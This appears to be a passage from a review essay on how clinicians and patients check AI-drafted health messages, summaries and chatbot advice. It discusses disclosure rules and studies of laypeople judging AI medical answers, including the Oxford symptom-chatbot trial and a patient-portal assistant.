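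The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone read every message, and patients might soon ignore a notice that appeared on all of them. But the law sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. Suppose a clinician sees only a summary that omits a patient's pregnancy, then reads and approves a reassuring reply about her cough. The clinic would not have to tell her that AI wrote the reply, even though a notice might have prompted her to check whether it accounted for her pregnancy.

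In a survey of health professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, those who used AI to write documents such as discharge summaries and referral letters said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line. Of these users, 64% had come across a clinically relevant error, and those who trusted the AI more checked less. If errors were spread evenly, three in ten would be in output that users hadn't checked line by line. Respondents may also overstate how carefully they check.

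Hospitals differ in what they tell patients about AI-drafted replies. UC San Diego automatically adds a line saying that a named doctor "reviewed and edited" the message, and UCHealth adds a similar one. UW Health tells patients that AI may help to draft replies, but does not label individual messages. An automatic statement that a doctor edited the message could be untrue if the doctor sent the draft unchanged, and it may reassure a patient who would otherwise have read the reply more critically.

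US medical device law also relies on human review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, but only if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If the advice is based on a summary of a patient's question, a clinician could hardly review that basis without the original message.

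## Studies of patients as reviewers

Patients are well suited to checking whether a summary is faithful because they know what they wrote and what they meant, while a clinician may see only the summary. Most patients lack the knowledge to check whether advice is medically sound, so a patient who corrects summaries well could still follow dangerous advice. Researchers have studied how laypeople judge advice far more than how patients correct summaries.

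Often nobody but the patient will check AI-generated health information. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey of 115 patients and relatives, 78% had not discussed such information with a health professional. AI answers also contain errors for patients to catch. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, which covers 888 answers to 222 questions, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama.

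### Asking for missing details before the message goes out

A model can prompt patients for missing details while they are still writing a message. Liu, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language model to guide patients*, tested this at Vanderbilt nearly two years before the health system added its drafting assistant to the portal. They chose seven real messages that had led to back-and-forth with staff. GPT-4 and CLAIR, a model trained on Vanderbilt's portal messages, generated follow-up questions for the patient. Five physicians scored these questions and the ones staff had actually sent on a scale up to 5, without knowing who or what had written them.

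| Source of the questions | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic staff | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| CLAIR | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4, simple instructions | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Staff asked short, clear questions but left a lot out. One patient with covid wanted something for a very sore throat, and the clinic's only question was whether they had strep. CLAIR's questions covered fever, shortness of breath and current medicines, among other things. When another patient requested antibiotics for a sinus infection, GPT-4 generated a question about whether they might be pregnant, which the clinic had not asked. Such a question could reveal an unmentioned pregnancy before anyone summarised or answered the message.

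But GPT-4's thoroughness would also make more work for patients. For a patient with a dull pain under the ribs, it wrote eight questions, one of which listed nine symptoms. Some patients would surely skip part of that or give up, but the study can't show how many, because no patients answered the questions.

Patients also use chatbots on their own to prepare what they will say. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study, one patient with gum disease used a model's suggestions to prepare three questions, which she brought to her appointment. They were about crown materials, chewing after the operation and discoloration. Preparing this way probably helped her make better use of a short visit, but it could also have kept her from raising a worry of her own that the model had no way to know about.

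### Patient corrections to a summary

*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) proposes that chatbots that interview patients before a visit should show them a short summary to correct. In its example, a patient who asks for a thyroid test has been tired for several months and has slept badly since changing shifts three weeks ago. The summary wrongly dates the tiredness from the shift change, and the patient corrects it. Without the correction, a clinician might well blame the new shifts and not look for other causes.

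Another of their examples would be harder for a patient to catch. A patient writes "I think this is anxiety", and the summary becomes "Symptoms caused by anxiety". A patient who believes the guess may see nothing wrong with stating it as fact. The change could matter a lot if a model then answers from the summary. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) reports that simulated patients who pressed a wrong self-diagnosis lowered models' accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points.

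Sorin and Klang warn that a patient's approval does not establish that every detail is correct. Approval rates would also be a poor measure of how well patients review summaries, because when few summaries contain errors, the rate changes little with the share of errors that patients catch. If 5% of summaries contained an error, the approval rate would be 95% if patients caught every error and 100% if they caught none.

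Patient review stops an error only if the patient reads the summary, notices the error and fixes it, and the system then passes on the corrected version. No trial seems to have measured how often each step succeeds. At hypothetical rates of 90%, 60%, 80% and 95%, review would stop 41% of errors. Sorin and Klang recommend that researchers record whether patients made corrections and whether the corrections reached the clinician, but the results they cite from seven studies of intake chatbots and related tools include no such figures.

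In a children's emergency department, 31 patients or caregivers gave their histories to ChatGPT while they waited. They rated its summaries favourably, but clinicians found that some details of earlier visits were missing. One would expect this if people check the statements in a summary but don't look for omissions.

In a Boston primary care clinic, patients had a supervised chat with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, before their appointments. The researchers excluded two of the 114 patients who started, after concerns about pregnancy or mental health emerged. Both patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart. Patients can evidently reveal important facts in conversation that their records lack, although two cases are too few to show how reliably this happens.

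Tao and colleagues report that in the PreA trial in China, patients who used the chatbot alone before a visit rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for patients who did not use it. The patients knew which group they were in, which may have raised the scores. The ratings also don't measure accuracy, since a visit can go smoothly even when the report contains a mistake that nobody mentions.

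Patients may be most useful for correcting personal details. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that models captured personal, emotional and value-based information less well than people who summarized the same conversations. A patient would notice at once if a summary failed to mention that they did not want pills.

### Recognising AI is different from recognising an error

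Several studies have tested whether laypeople can tell a chatbot's answer from a clinician's. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, showed 392 US adults ten real questions from patients, each with one answer. Participants knew that ChatGPT had written five of the answers and could earn up to $3 extra for guessing correctly. They correctly identified about 65% of both the chatbot's and the clinician's answers, though accuracy ranged from 49% to 86% by question.

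Other studies found lower accuracy in identifying the author. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers one study in which volunteers named the right author 59% of the time and another in which patient advisers could not tell who wrote 76% of the messages. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that people did about as well as chance and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

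These results don't show whether people can spot bad advice. Nov and colleagues deliberately did not check the accuracy of the answers, so a participant could have scored ten out of ten without noticing any mistakes. Even if people could always recognise AI answers, that ability would not help much. Physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues judged 84 of 150 AI answers to be accurate and 66 to be of low accuracy. Someone who rejected every AI answer would have rejected more good answers than bad ones, and would still have accepted any mistakes in the doctors' answers.

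Telling people that AI wrote an answer has a similar weakness. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice as slightly less reliable and less empathic when its label named AI as the author or co-author. In one experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor with AI's help. Participants trusted accurate AI answers less under the two AI labels than under the doctor's, but the label did not detectably change their trust in inaccurate ones. On this evidence, a notice like the one California requires could make patients warier of accurate advice without protecting them from inaccurate advice.

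People say they would be more careful with medical questions. In the survey by Nov and colleagues, 80% said they could trust a chatbot with matters such as scheduling, but only 38% said the same about treatment advice. These general opinions may not predict how people react to a fluent answer on the screen.

### How laypeople judge inaccurate answers

Shekar and colleagues also had participants judge the answers themselves, without knowing who had written them. Of the 90 answers, 30 came from doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and 60 came from GPT-3. Physicians had rated half of the GPT-3 answers as accurate and half as inaccurate. Each of the 96 participants read ten answers.

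| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, inaccurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants caught 13% of the inaccurate AI answers, if judging an answer invalid counts as catching it. They also rejected 5% of the accurate AI answers and 19% of the doctors' answers, so they were more likely to reject a doctor's answer than an inaccurate one from the model. This is perhaps partly because they found the doctors' answers harder to understand. Some are quite hard to read, including one that opens by objecting to the question because pacemakers do not "perform" heartbeats.

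*NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The title may be a little too strong, because an answer labelled inaccurate was not necessarily wrong. Four physicians rated each answer's accuracy as yes, maybe or no, and three maybes were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group. In a later comparison, they rated the AI's answers lower, but at least three of the four knew which answers came from AI. Another six physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the answers that participants "overtrusted" may therefore have been acceptable.

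Laypeople did much better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The 115 participants, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged whether the advice in 15 short chatbot exchanges was accurate. Five of the exchanges contained bad advice.

| Problem in the exchange with bad advice | Rejected it | Neutral | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
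| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 23% | 36% |

On average, participants rejected 58% of the bad advice and 14% of the good. The two studies probably differ so much because these errors were easier to see. The bad heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", which is sweeping enough to make people doubt it. The bad headache answer blamed eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. That sounds sensible, and more than a third of the participants accepted it, although a headache with disturbed vision can be a sign of something serious.

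Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the answers without consulting a clinician and showed everyone the exchanges in the same order, so the percentages are rough. Adding a disclaimer made no consistent difference to whether people said they would seek a second opinion. 50% to 89% said they would after advice with a disclaimer, and 41% to 88% after advice without one.

Satisfaction ratings are an even less direct measure of whether patients notice errors. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, had 30 volunteers rate replies to real portal messages. Average satisfaction was 3.96 out of 5 for the AI's replies and 3.05 for clinicians' replies, which were less than a fifth as long. The team concluded that satisfaction did not always match clinicians' judgments of quality, because the volunteers were most satisfied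 with the AI's cardiology answers, while the clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest. But the volunteers' average ratings were 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference that could easily be chance.

A larger experiment, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, also found higher satisfaction with AI drafts (85.0%) than with human ones (75.6%). *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared laypeople's ratings with physicians' more directly. Laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those as more accurate. Both patterns are uncertain because the study included ten laypeople and five physicians.

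### The Oxford trial of chatbots for symptoms

In the studies above, people read finished answers to other people's questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how people fare when they ask the questions themselves. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, to imagine experiencing at home. Participants had to choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any method they would normally use, which was mostly a web search.

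When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than these users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

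Some of the loss occurred because people left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of what was needed. In 7 of those 16, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. This limits how much a confirmation screen can help with question summaries. A patient can confirm that a summary matches their message, but both will lack any symptom the patient didn't think worth mentioning.

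More information was lost when people read the answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so users must have left it out of their final answer in at least about half of those cases. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions that users finally listed. Users were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

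A patient also sees only their own conversation. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The difference would have alarmed anyone who saw both answers, but the second user saw only their own.

A few people found ways to check. Some steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one seems to have deliberately held back information, then used it to test the conditions the model suggested. This is clever, but it leaves the model answering an incomplete question. Two others appeared to treat the model as a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

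The trial is the best evidence available on the public's use of chatbots for symptoms, but the participants were not ill and the models date from 2024. Newer chatbots may be better at drawing out missing details. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 76% of its answers in the ChatGPT app, 91% in ChatGPT's health mode, and 54% through the programming interface that researchers usually use. GPT-5.4 asked less often in the app (52%) than through the interface (77%). Studies that rely on the programming interface may therefore give a wrong estimate of how often chatbots ask the public for more information.

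### A chatbot inside a patient portal

*Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, run on GPT-4.1, that explains test results to patients of UC San Diego Health. In the summer of 2025, 131 patients tried it with their own results in a test copy of Epic's portal and completed a survey. Some of the paper's authors work for Epic.

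Most of the safeguards were applied before patients asked their questions. Engineers and quality managers reviewed the assistant's instructions, which were to use only the test results provided, never invent any, and write at a sixth-grade reading level. Members of the research team checked some responses for accuracy at the start. After that, nobody logged the answers or systematically reviewed them for errors or unsafe recommendations, which left the patients as the only reviewers.

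The survey measured usability, not how well they did that job. Usability scored 81 out of 100, and 77% of respondents said they were very or extremely likely to use the assistant again. A patient who received a wrong but clear explanation could have given the same answers.

One patient whose pathology report described several colon polyps asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that the benign result for one polyp was reassuring, but that its size still called for continued surveillance. They add that the patient might have benefited from guidance on what to ask. If an answer left out the need for surveillance, the patient would have little reason to notice.

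The vendor now also runs thousands of simulated conversations with AI-generated patients of different ages and levels of literacy. An AI grader scores the answers for quality and safety, and people periodically audit the grader. This should find many faults that a handful of testers would miss, but the Oxford trial gives reason for caution about simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model, the simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. A grader that reads simulated conversations may therefore approve an assistant that real patients misunderstand.

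### Health literacy and language

Patients who struggle with medical text are likely to find review harder, but there is little evidence on this. Denecke and Gabarron found no association between health literacy and trust in a chatbot's advice, but participants rated their own literacy, and only 6 of the 115 rated it as low. In the portal study, 82% of participants had a college degree. Those without one were more inclined to use the assistant again, which could help or harm them depending on whether its answers are right.

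Reading level alone could make a patient's review ineffective, because someone who can't follow an explanation can hardly judge whether it fits their case. The portal assistant was meant to write at a sixth-grade level, but Pu and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's answers in the ChatGPT app at nearly a twelfth-grade level.

The PreA trial gives more reason to think that people with little schooling can use such tools. About 15% of its participants had no more than a primary education, and the chatbot accepted speech as well as text. Consultations became shorter at every level of education, and help from staff made no significant difference. But 22% of the participants were care partners rather than patients, and answering a chatbot's questions is easier than finding a mistake in its report. Participants had trouble correcting errors during the development of P&P Care, another chatbot that Sorin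 and Klang describe.

The most relevant evidence Sorin and Klang cite on patients who use a second language comes from human interpreters. In children's emergency visits, a smaller proportion of errors had potential clinical consequences with a professional interpreter than with an untrained one or none. Sorin and Klang recommend that patients check a summary in the language they used, even if the clinician receives a translation. This lets patients find mistakes in the summary, but any translation errors would be introduced after they approve it, in a language they may not be able to read.
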